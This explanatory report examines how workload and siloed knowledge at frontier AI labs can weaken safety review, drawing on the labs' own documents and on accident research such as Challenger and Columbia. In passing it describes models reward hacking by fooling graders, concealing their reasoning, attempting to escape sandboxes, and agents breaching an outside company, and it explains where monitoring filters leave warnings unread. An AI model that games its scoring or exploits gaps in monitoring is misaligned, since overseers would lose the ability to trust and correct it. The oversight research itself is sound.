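# Staff overload and safety lapses at frontier AI labs

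## How safety work at a frontier lab depends on staff time

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. They rely on a lot of software to keep their models safe, much of it built on other AI models, but people still set it up, read what it flags and decide what to do next. Whether those people have enough time and know enough about each other's work depends on how the lab is organised as much as on its technology.

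Accident researchers have long asked the same question about power stations and space programmes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) extends the comparison to AI developers, citing Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger shuttle. It lists "organizational risks" among four main sources of catastrophic AI risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. An auditor who tests a model in isolation can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the company that runs it.

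### Capacity, overload and related terms

Organisational capacity is the amount of work that an organisation's people, tools and procedures can handle in a given time at a given quality. Overload occurs when work needing attention arrives faster than the organisation can handle it at the intended quality. Utilisation measures this as the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which people and tools can handle it. If a team can properly judge 50 warnings a week and 60 arrive, utilisation is 1.2. The team can let ten warnings a week pile up, spend less time on each, or raise the threshold for what counts as a warning, but only the backlog is easy to see from outside.

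A safety lapse occurs when someone misses or wrongly dismisses a hazard, fault or warning. (The everyday word, "oversight", also means supervision in AI safety.) Lapses can come from overload or from thin understanding, where no person or team knows enough about a system, or about what other teams have seen, to recognise a hazard. Even a reviewer with enough time will approve a faulty item if only another team knows the fact that makes it faulty.

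Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats hazards, warnings and dissent. It can decay through normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from the rules because it has not yet led to harm.

### Approving what the model trains on

Before release, a frontier model is trained partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and earns reward for success. An RL environment is a set of these tasks with automatic scoring. Flawed scoring can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns reward in an unintended way without doing the task. It might finish only the part that the scorer checks, or state a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it.

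Someone has to catch problems in a training environment before it is used in a training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an arrangement in which environment owners build and repair the environments, while separate quality and monitoring teams maintain the review system. Software reviews every environment before and during a run, and a person judges whatever it flags. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the check before training looks for reward hacks and for mismatches between the task in the prompt and the behavior the scoring rewards. Anthropic also scored environments on whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and staff read the highest-scoring ones.

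Reviewing flags well takes both the environment's owner and the monitoring team. The owner knows what an honest solution to the task looks like, so they can tell whether a flag is a false alarm. The monitoring team can see the same odd behaviour in several environments, whose owners may not know about each other's work. The researchers running the training need to hear from both to decide whether a change in the model's behaviour justifies stopping the run.

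Automation changes the work staff do on safety but doesn't eliminate it. Because Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's score. If they had read only the transcripts the monitors flagged, they would have learned little about what the monitors missed.

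### Running evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, often before release. Evaluators depend on the training teams for facts that the test itself may not reveal. The most basic is whether the model has trained on the test or something close to it, since a good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. People and software can also check a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers, for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought because this might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. An evaluator who is reassured by a clean chain of thought therefore needs to know whether the training teams avoided training on it.

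Dangerous tests also involve the security team. Labs run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from outside systems. For tests of hacking ability on pre-release models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic asks outside evaluators and its own staff to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close human supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other routes, and to state in the prompt which targets and networks are off limits. These steps aren't intellectually hard, but each takes time from someone who understands the setup, such as security staff who know what the sandbox blocks or evaluators who know which tests need internet access.

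Staff then have to interpret the scores. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, automated tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities. Some can help rule out that a model has crossed a risk threshold but cannot establish that it has. Staff add evidence from expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), consultations and outside evaluations that OpenAI calls resource-intensive. The verdict is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". More testing can improve this judgement, as can more time to think about the tests already done.

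### Answering alerts

Labs use new models internally before, and sometimes instead of, releasing them. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI has a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious cases to people. Anthropic reported that in its similar system, as of April 2026, monitors scanned most internal use of AI agents, further software filtered out common false alarms, and researchers each week then read on the order of 50 trajectories (records of one model's actions on a task). In one branch of the system, the second filter discarded 95% of what the first one flagged.

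When filtering limits how much staff read, their reading load is a poor measure of how much misbehaviour there is. If the models' use doubled, staff could keep reading 50 trajectories a week by filtering more strictly, but more warnings would then go unread. The design of the filter therefore matters as much as how diligently staff read.

Some alerts cannot wait for a weekly review. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt during testing, ends the task and alerts a human. On-call staff then have to work out quickly whether the behavior is harmless or the start of something worse. Reports also come from outside the monitoring system. OpenAI lists employees, users, regulators and the press among its sources, and has procedures for rating a case's severity, notifying the right teams and sending in a response team. Once a model is on sale, OpenAI (2025) relies on platform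 safety teams to watch how people use it and pass the lessons to safety teams further upstream. Product staff may therefore be the first to see signs of a fault that only researchers can explain.

How far to pursue an alert is also a decision about staff time. At Anthropic, employees report strange behaviour on the internal Slack and weigh several factors in deciding how much effort an investigation deserves. Major problems may get a task force, while rare failures with no clear path to a serious incident are less likely to be investigated. Anthropic also deliberately left some issues alone, including models' tendency towards whistleblowing, because it had not done the root-cause analysis needed for a principled fix. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, as long as the people sorting the cases can tell which ones matter.

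### Writing the safety report and deciding on release

The safety report summarises all of this for outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Subject experts draft the report, and colleagues check the method and evidence for gaps. A drafter who had not heard that a monitor had stopped working would describe it as working, and a reviewer might well have no reason to doubt it.

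Good review takes time. For a risk report that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in October 2025, the drafters went through multiple rounds of revision with an internal stress-testing team and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Both also wrote their own reviews, and the exchange led the drafters to substantially revise their account of the threats. A lab may also use staff judgement as evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based one capability determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models.

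Very few people make the final decision to deploy a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide whether to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, both of which must explicitly approve if the case for deployment relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, a cross-functional Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to leadership, and a board committee can delay a major release. Outsiders doubt how firm these checks are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the advisory group, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that the board committee "supposedly"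 has the power to halt a release.

It is now less clear who does the preparatory work at OpenAI. In late 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness to run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds, working across research, policy and product teams (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026 it merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that same month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

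### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim that overload makes frontier labs less safe is a chain of four links:

1. Rapid growth and competition add to the work that needs attention.
2. The added load cuts the time or knowledge that staff apply to each item.
3. Staff miss hazards as a result, or see them and wrongly dismiss them.
4. Harm follows, or the lab makes safety claims that are unreliable.

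Any link in this chain can fail. Growth in headcount and code brings more reviewers as well as more to review, and better tools can raise capacity faster than the load rises. A tired reviewer may still catch the fault, or a second safeguard may stop it doing damage. The chain is also narrower than the general worry about organisations. In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues pick out weak investment in safety research, poor understanding of how to make safety advance faster than capability, and the suppression of internal concerns, all of which could occur at a lab whose staff are not overworked.

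A rival explanation for safety lapses is that leaders rank speed above safety, so staff report a hazard and someone senior goes ahead anyway. This is hard to separate from overload because leaders also decide how many people do safety work, and a preference for speed may lead them to assign too few. Anthropic acknowledges that reducing risk takes effort from several teams, sometimes to the detriment of their own work, and can conflict with short-term business goals. A case in which leaders fully considered a warning and overruled it would be evidence against overload as the cause.

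The problem may instead be technically hard. If nobody knows how to detect a certain kind of deception in a model, a reviewer will miss it whether they have ten minutes or a month. Alternatively, the error rate may be the same at any workload. A lab that reviews twice as many environments will then make about twice as many mistakes, and its staff may well feel busier, but the load has not made their judgement worse. Evidence supports the overload account only if it shows that staff miss a larger share of hazards when they have less time or knowledge available for each one.

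### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models of overload can show that the causal chain from overload to safety lapses is coherent, and under what conditions a modest rise in load would do serious damage, but not whether a given lab meets those conditions. Experiments on workers in other fields are better suited to testing whether load causes errors, since a researcher can vary the load and hold the task steady. The results are hard to apply to someone reading an AI model's transcripts, who has different tools and often no agreed right answer to check against.

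The labs' own incident reports are the best public source on what went wrong and what harm followed. They are less useful for explaining why it happened, unless the lab also discloses how much work the people involved had and what they knew at the time. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. They want auditors to see governance records and interview staff. Auditors would need roughly that much access to tell whether a reviewer had too much work or was overruled.

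Staff accounts can already provide that level of detail, since an employee may know that a test was cut short and who cut it. But people who speak publicly are not a random sample of their colleagues, and few of them see the whole company. Measurements of headcount, code and review time help show whether workload is growing faster than capacity, but on their own they can't show whether staff missed hazards.

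A lab comes closest to running an experiment on overload when it pauses work or moves people onto safety. If lapses become rarer once staff have more time, that is evidence for overload over technical difficulty as the cause. But a lab that pauses usually changes its tools and rules at the same time, which could also reduce lapses. It also looks harder for faults, so it can find more of them even if staff make them at the same rate.

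## Theories of how overload and divided knowledge lead to accidents

### A queue with one reviewer

The simplest formal model of overload is a queue. Flags arrive at random, an average of λ a day, and one reviewer can judge an average of μ a day. If λ is less than μ, the average time from a flag's arrival to the reviewer's verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days.

To derive this result, suppose an average of L flags, including the one under review, are already in the system when a new one arrives. Each of these flags and the new one takes an average of 1/μ days to review, so the new flag's average time in the system is W = (L + 1)/μ. The average number of flags in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, so L = λW. Substituting λW for L gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to W = 1/(μ − λ).

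For a reviewer who can judge 20 flags a day, the formula gives these averages:

| Flags arriving per day | Utilisation | Flags waiting or under review | Time from arrival to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 4 | a quarter of a day |
| 19 | 0.95 | 19 | one day |
| 21 | 1.05 | grows by about one a day | keeps growing |

When the number of flags rises from 16 to 19 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, each flag takes four times as long. At 21 flags a day, the formula no longer applies because the average time never stabilizes. After 100 working days at that rate, a new flag would join about 100 others and wait about five days.

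Delays grow well before a reviewer is overloaded because work arrives unevenly. If a reviewer could clear 20 flags a day, and 19 came at equal intervals and took the same time each, none would have to wait. When flags come at random, the reviewer sometimes has none to review and can't save that time for the next busy spell. Only the surplus capacity, μ − λ (the rate at which the reviewer can clear flags minus the rate at which they arrive), is available to work off a burst. If eight extra flags arrive one morning, the reviewer needs about two days to catch up when the usual load is 16 a day, but about eight days when it is 19, which makes another burst much more likely to arrive before the reviewer has caught up.

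The exact formula makes the strong assumptions that flags arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary widely around their mean (following an exponential distribution), and that nobody drops a flag from the queue. The figures are long-run averages, and at 19 flags a day a queue that starts empty takes months to reach them. Steadier review times would shorten the wait, but it would still rise steeply as λ approached μ.

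The model assumes that the reviewer stays equally fast and accurate however long the queue gets, which is its least realistic assumption for safety work. It can therefore explain delay but not error. Delay leads to a safety lapse only if the work under review continues in the meantime, for example if a training run uses environments from a backlog of flagged ones, like the backlog Anthropic has reported. To explain why overloaded people also make worse judgements, a model has to include the backlog's effect on the reviewer.

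### How a backlog can slow the people clearing it

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built such a model from case studies of disasters and research on stress. They started with the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people. The crew of the KLM aircraft had dealt with a diversion, a limit on their duty hours, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None of these was especially unusual, but they came close together, and the captain began his take-off without clearance.

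The model covers interruptions that people already know how to handle and can't safely ignore. It measures each one by the mental steps needed to resolve it, so for an air traffic controller an aircraft with severe mechanical problems counts for more than an ordinary arrival. The model then works as follows:

1. Interruptions arrive and join a stock of pending ones. Any that staff handle wrongly stay in the stock.
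2. Dividing the pending stock by the time available to clear it gives the pace that staff need to reach.
3. Stress is the pace they need divided by their normal pace. If staff normally resolve ten interruptions a minute and want to clear the stock within a minute, ten pending interruptions give a stress level of 1, and 25 give a level of 2.5.
4. Stress changes the pace they actually achieve. Moderate stress speeds people up. Beyond a certain level they lose track of what is pending, fix on one reading of the situation and resolve fewer interruptions correctly.

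On the rising part of this curve, a larger backlog makes people work faster, which shrinks the backlog. On the falling part, it makes them work more slowly, so the backlog grows further. The tipping point is the backlog at which stressed staff resolve interruptions exactly as fast as new ones arrive. If the backlog is slightly smaller than this, they catch up, but if it is slightly larger, they keep falling further behind.

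Small differences in load can therefore have very different results. When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the arrival rate for one simulated minute, the system returned to normal. When they raised it by 120% for one minute, staff sped up at first. But by about the seventh minute, long after the arrival rate had returned to normal, they were resolving interruptions more slowly than new ones arrived, and the backlog kept growing. In the simple queue, a reviewer with any surplus capacity eventually clears a one-off burst, but in this model, staff past the tipping point recover only if someone reduces the arrivals, takes work away from them or adds capacity.

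Rudolph and Repenning see such a rescue in what happened one night on an aircraft carrier, when several aircraft with mechanical faults were waiting to land. The crew sent one to an airfield ashore. That aircraft ran out of fuel on the way and its pilots ejected, at a cost of at least $38 million, but the others landed safely.

Irregular arrivals can also cause a collapse even if the average load doesn't rise. In one pair of simulations, doubling the standard deviation of the arrival rate, from 10% to 20% of the mean, led to a collapse after about an hour. Survival time also depends heavily on luck. At the lowest level of variation tested, simulated organisations survived for between 78 and 15,000 minutes. With a higher average load, less bad luck is needed to cause a collapse, because the normal backlog is closer to the tipping point. At maximum output the two coincide, and the slightest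 disturbance starts a collapse. Extra staff and better filtering widen the gap, but the tipping point remains as long as unresolved work accumulates and high enough stress harms performance.

Until the tipping point, asking staff for a little more effort works every time, so managers come to expect that it always will. Once the backlog is large, stopping to rethink is risky because it takes time that staff need to clear the backlog. Rudolph and Repenning therefore favour some rules that are set in advance and followed without debate, such as the fixed hour at which climbers on Everest turn back whether or not they have reached the summit. A lab could similarly decide before a training run which warnings would lead it to stop the run.

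The model is a simulation, and Rudolph and Repenning did not fit it to measurements from any organisation. It also depends on the inverted-U relation between stress and performance. That idea began with experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and critics doubt that it applies so widely. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for tasks that people must finish in minutes or a few hours, but acknowledge that studies of stress lasting weeks or months often fail to find the curve. The model therefore suits on-call staff with several live alerts much better than a reviewer with a month's worth of environments to read.

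It also leaves out that a lab employee, unlike a pilot with an engine fault, can close an alert unread and the lab will carry on as usual. Closing the alert relieves the stress and prevents the collapse, but it may let a hazard through.

### The capability trap

Overload can also reduce capacity over months or years. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries including cars, semiconductors and telecommunications. In its model, output is the time people spend working multiplied by capability, which is the output per hour given the available tools, procedures and skills. Time spent on improvement raises capability after a delay, and capability decays without maintenance.

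When output falls short, managers can ask for more hours or invest in improvement. Longer hours help at once, but people soon run out of extra hours and start taking time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises again, and for a while nothing seems to suffer because capability takes time to decay. When it does, output falls short once more, and staff have even less time to repair the damage. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Getting out is hard because output falls as soon as people put time back into improvement, while the gains come later.

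Suppose the reviewer from the queueing example could judge 25 flags a day but spends a fifth of her time improving the filters that produce them, so she judges only 20. When arrivals reach 21, she stops work on the filters, judges 25 a day and clears the backlog. Over the following months, the neglected filters produce flags that are more confusing and take longer to judge, and her full-time rate drops to 20. She falls behind again and has no time left to repair the filters.

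Managers in this position tend to blame their staff. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and pressures staff to provide them. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other slack, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees the equivalent of six extra hours of output and concludes that people had not been working hard enough, overestimating the slack by a factor of three. Staff may help to hide the resulting problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first.

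New tools can reduce output at first. At a company that had spent millions on a new product development process, engineers told Repenning and Sterman that they had to learn the tools while doing their normal design work, and some worked evenings, weekends and through Christmas. Managers blamed the new process's failure on a lack of discipline. A lab that gives overloaded reviewers a better monitoring system might see the same short-term drop in output and wrongly conclude that the system doesn't work.

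Most of this evidence concerns productivity and product quality rather than accidents, though *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, extends the idea to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. The trap also depends on the same people doing both the daily work and the improvement work. A lab could avoid it by having a separate team, or AI models, improve its review tools. But Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear off faster where products and staff change quickly, as they do at frontier labs.

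### Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy

The queue and the two feedback models assume that people would deal with hazards properly if they had time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which experienced engineers and managers had known about the hazard for years. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas blew past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its boosters. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for, but the shuttles kept returning safely and staff came to accept the erosion as a tolerable risk. Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

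*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) stresses that, in Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe, and that their organisation had given them information and habits of thought that supported this belief. Vaughan's related idea of structural secrecy is that when an organisation divides work between teams and reports it up through layers of management, facts fail to reach the people who need them even if nobody is hiding anything. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes the presidential commission on Challenger, which thought it "highly unlikely" that the people who decided to launch would have done so if they had known all the facts.

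Both processes can happen without overload. A team with a light workload can get used to a fault, and a well-staffed organisation can leave the information needed to recognise a danger split between departments. But a heavy schedule can speed up normalisation. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, observed that when engineering work can't keep up with the launch schedule, people alter the safety criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they can still certify flights in time. On this account, overload leads people to lower the standard, and the workload then looks manageable again.

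### The loss of Columbia

Columbia, another space shuttle, broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing, making a hole. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's history and culture as much weight as this physical cause.

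No shuttle mission had met NASA's requirements on debris impacts. Staff at first treated foam loss as a serious safety concern, but over 22 years they came to see it as a maintenance problem. The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, near a point where the tank attached to the shuttle. According to the Board's chapter *History As Cause*, foam came off this ramp on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. When a shuttle lost bipod foam in October 2002, managers chose for the first time not to class such a loss as an in-flight anomaly. They told the tank team to find the cause, but set a deadline after the next launch and later moved it to after Columbia's launch.

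By then the shuttles had survived six known losses of bipod foam, two of which nobody had noticed at the time. This was weak evidence that foam loss was safe. Even if each loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, six safe returns in a row would happen about a quarter of the time.

NASA was also under heavy schedule pressure. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the agency hoped to regain the trust of the White House and Congress by launching a key section of it on 19 February 2004. To meet that date, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To make up lost time, managers authorised work over the winter holidays, cut back some tests and had staff do more tasks in parallel. Meanwhile, the shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in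 a decade, and NASA had cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half.

Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure to meet the date, but much of the workforce disagreed, and the Board sided with the workforce. One employee "wasn't convinced that people were being given enough time" to solve problems correctly. Yet the Board also found that NASA had dealt well with the technical faults that grounded the fleet that summer. The evidence shows that managers were under schedule pressure when they downgraded the foam problem, but not that the pressure caused them to do so.

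Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen the launch footage wanted images of the wing. The news site Spaceflight Now, which reprinted the Board's account of the flight, lists three requests for imagery and at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The programme never authorised the images. The engineers assessing the debris strike had the right expertise but an unclear remit and little direct connection to the team managing the mission. The Board calls this lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication. That explanation fits Vaughan's account of structural secrecy well.

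The refused requests for pictures are much weaker evidence of overload. According to the Board, programme leaders decided that the strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. They spent at least as much time making sure people followed the proper procedure as finding out why anyone wanted a picture. They also assumed, without study, that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. More time would not have helped these managers, because they thought they already had the answer. The problem was also partly technical, since according to the Board's findings, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off the tank. The case for overload is stronger in the months before launch, when the date for explaining the foam loss kept moving and the launches went ahead.

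### Normal accidents and high-reliability theory

Accident researchers disagree about whether better organisation can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, faults interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards may not help because each one adds more parts that can interact.

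High-reliability theorists, including Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They attribute this record to habits that other organisations could adopt, such as investigating small anomalies and giving people overlapping responsibilities so that they check each other's work.

The practical dispute is over whether another layer of checking makes a system safer. For example, Anthropic's second filter for agent monitoring removes likely false alarms before researchers read what is left. A high-reliability theorist could say that this gives researchers time to read carefully. Perrow's followers could reply that the filter adds another place where a hazard can be missed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that an added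 control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

The track records of well-run organisations don't settle whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable. The Columbia board pointed to the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme encourages minority opinions, records why each technical requirement exists and keeps its director in post for at least eight years. This shows that a very good record is possible with dangerous technology. But Perrow's supporters can reply that naval reactors are simpler than a shuttle, or that the accident hasn't happened yet. As Kroll and colleagues point out, a period without accidents doesn't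 prove that a system was safe.

The Board used high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed, and thought that a belief in inevitable accidents could lead managers to accept risks they could have prevented. It also took from Perrow a warning against blind faith in redundant safeguards. Rudolph and Repenning add that vulnerability can change within minutes. A crew that easily handles a small fault in a quiet hour may not cope with the same fault during a busy one, so two organisations with identical technology and procedures could face different risks if one has more slack.

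### Applying accident theory to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's work to frontier labs. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and pick out four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
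- Past success gives false assurance that the next step is safe.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from people with the authority to act.
- Independent supervision weakens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

They think all four are present at AI labs, where competition is intense, an uneventful release seems to show that the earlier tests were sound, and companies write and enforce their own safety policies. In their view, a lab could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster, because people normalise a risk by following the process rather than by breaking its rules.

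The argument is more convincing as a list of things to look for than as a finding about the labs. Barkett and colleagues claim that people urging caution now bear the burden of proof, but they cite four general works on AI risk and competition, three of them from 2018 or earlier, rather than records of release decisions. Their main evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers have left labs and publicly accused them of putting products first. But if leaders heard a concern and overruled it, that is better evidence of their priorities than of divided knowledge. A clearer example of structural secrecy would be a warning that never reached the people deciding, as happened before OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

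Normalisation of deviance also requires an existing norm. NASA had written requirements on debris, so investigators could measure how far its practice had drifted. AI developers are still writing their standards while they build and release models, and Barkett and colleagues worry that whatever the industry does will become the standard. Labs do have some norms that outsiders could track, such as Anthropic's aim of not training on the chain of thought. If breaches of that aim recurred and staff gradually stopped treating them as serious, that would be a clear example of normalisation.

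Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that uses public documents. Labs often revise their safety policies, and each change could reflect learning or the gradual normalising of risk. Revisions should follow new safety information if labs are learning, whereas if they are normalising risk, revisions should follow competitors' moves and the wording should become more permissive. The test could help separate the effect of labs' priorities from other causes, but it would reveal little about workload.

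Kroll and colleagues cover AI systems more widely, including medical algorithms and self-driving cars, and draw on systems safety. Like Brundage and colleagues, they argue that testing a model in isolation can't establish that it is safe. Their list of lessons from past disasters separates several causes that are often lumped together as "culture". The closest to overload is "permanent rush cultures", in which people who fall behind make up the time by cutting safety margins. Their examples include the submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the US Navy shortened its planned overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. Hiring more people may not help quickly, because adding programmers to a project can slow it down by increasing the need for coordination, as software managers found decades ago.

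"No bad news" cultures can exist at any workload. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found through a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues also discuss accidents in which every component worked as its designers intended. A reviewer with plenty of time could check each part of such a system thoroughly, approve them all, and still miss the hazard.

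Their account of AI companies relies mostly on familiar features of the technology industry, such as rapid product cycles and talk of an "AI race". They don't measure the workload at any lab, but they describe a software practice that ties the pace of work to safety. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, managers agree on an "error budget", an acceptable amount of failure, before the pressure builds, much as the climbers set a turnaround time. If a service exceeds its budget, the team delays new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The practice works best for failures that are easy to count, such as minutes of downtime, and is much harder to apply to subtle changes in a model's behaviour.

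### How far the analogy holds

Accident theory draws heavily on cases that researchers chose because they ended badly. Suppose that 90 out of 100 organisations running dangerous technology are under schedule pressure, and that accidents happen at random across all 100. About nine in ten accident investigations would then find schedule pressure, even though it had caused none of the accidents. To show that pressure contributes to accidents, researchers would have to compare accident rates in organisations with more and less of it. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit and say that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

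They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered. This makes it more plausible that AI labs have the problem too. But if the problem is that common, most organisations with it must go most years without a disaster. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between its return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia.

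Hindsight makes it hard to judge the people involved. An investigator knows which warning mattered and can trace it back through years of memos, but at the time it was one of many. Rudolph and Repenning note that the O-ring problem on Challenger was among a large number of open risk issues that staff had to resolve within a fixed time. Shuttle managers in 2003 were watching the engines and boosters closely, partly because of Challenger, and foam seemed minor by comparison. Accident reports rarely record how many equally serious-looking warnings staff handled correctly, so readers can't tell from them whether staff handled a smaller share correctly as the load rose. Normalisation is also hard to identify at a lab today, because a policy change that looks like sensible adaptation now can look like drift after an accident.

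An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but AI researchers often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or harmless noise. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, because people can't correct problems they can't see. They concede that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but doubt that this awareness is enough.

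Labs also have opportunities that NASA lacked. The shuttle programme might fly only a handful of missions in a year, and each took months to prepare. A lab can test a saved copy of a model thousands of times, and it keeps written records of much of what its models do. It can also measure how workload affects review by planting known faults in the environments and transcripts that staff check, varying how many items each person receives, and counting how many of the faults they catch.

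## Experiments on fatigue, workload and handovers

The nearest thing to such an experiment comes from hospitals, where researchers have changed doctors' hours, followed them around the wards and counted their mistakes. Most were residents, who are qualified doctors training in a speciality. US hospitals call first-year residents interns, and many have traditionally had them work shifts of 24 hours or more.

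A tired doctor has less capacity, an extra patient adds to the load, and a poor handover (the transfer of a patient's care from one doctor to another) can leave the next doctor knowing too little about the case. A new rota often changes fatigue, workload and handovers at once, so it can be hard to tell which one made the difference.

### Shorter shifts with an extra intern

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work. Each stayed overnight every third night and was scheduled for about 80 hours a week, with up to 34 hours at a stretch. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, each scheduled for at most 63 hours a week and about 16 hours at a stretch. Each intern spent three weeks on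 each schedule, and the researchers randomly chose which unit they worked in under each schedule.

Doctors followed the interns day and night. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule an intern was on, then judged each suspected error. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. The rates below are per 1,000 patient-days, where one patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day.

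| Type of error | Traditional schedule | Shorter schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by interns | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Serious diagnostic errors by interns | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Errors by interns that harmed a patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| Serious errors by all staff | 193.2 | 158.4 |

Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The gap in diagnostic errors is much wider but comes from only 24 errors on the traditional schedule and three on the other. The difference in harm could easily be due to chance. If the true rates of harm had differed by a quarter, the study would have had only an 11% chance of detecting the difference.

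Adding a fourth intern kept each doctor's daily workload roughly constant while hours fell. Interns worked nearly 20 hours a week less and slept almost an hour a day more. The trial is therefore good evidence that long hours cause errors, but it doesn't test what happens when each doctor has too many patients. Errors fell even though handovers often went badly. Interns never fully adopted a handover template, and those on night duty often didn't know details about patients a colleague had admitted that day. One weakness is that the physicians who watched for errors knew which schedule each intern was on.

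### Two large trials of flexible hours

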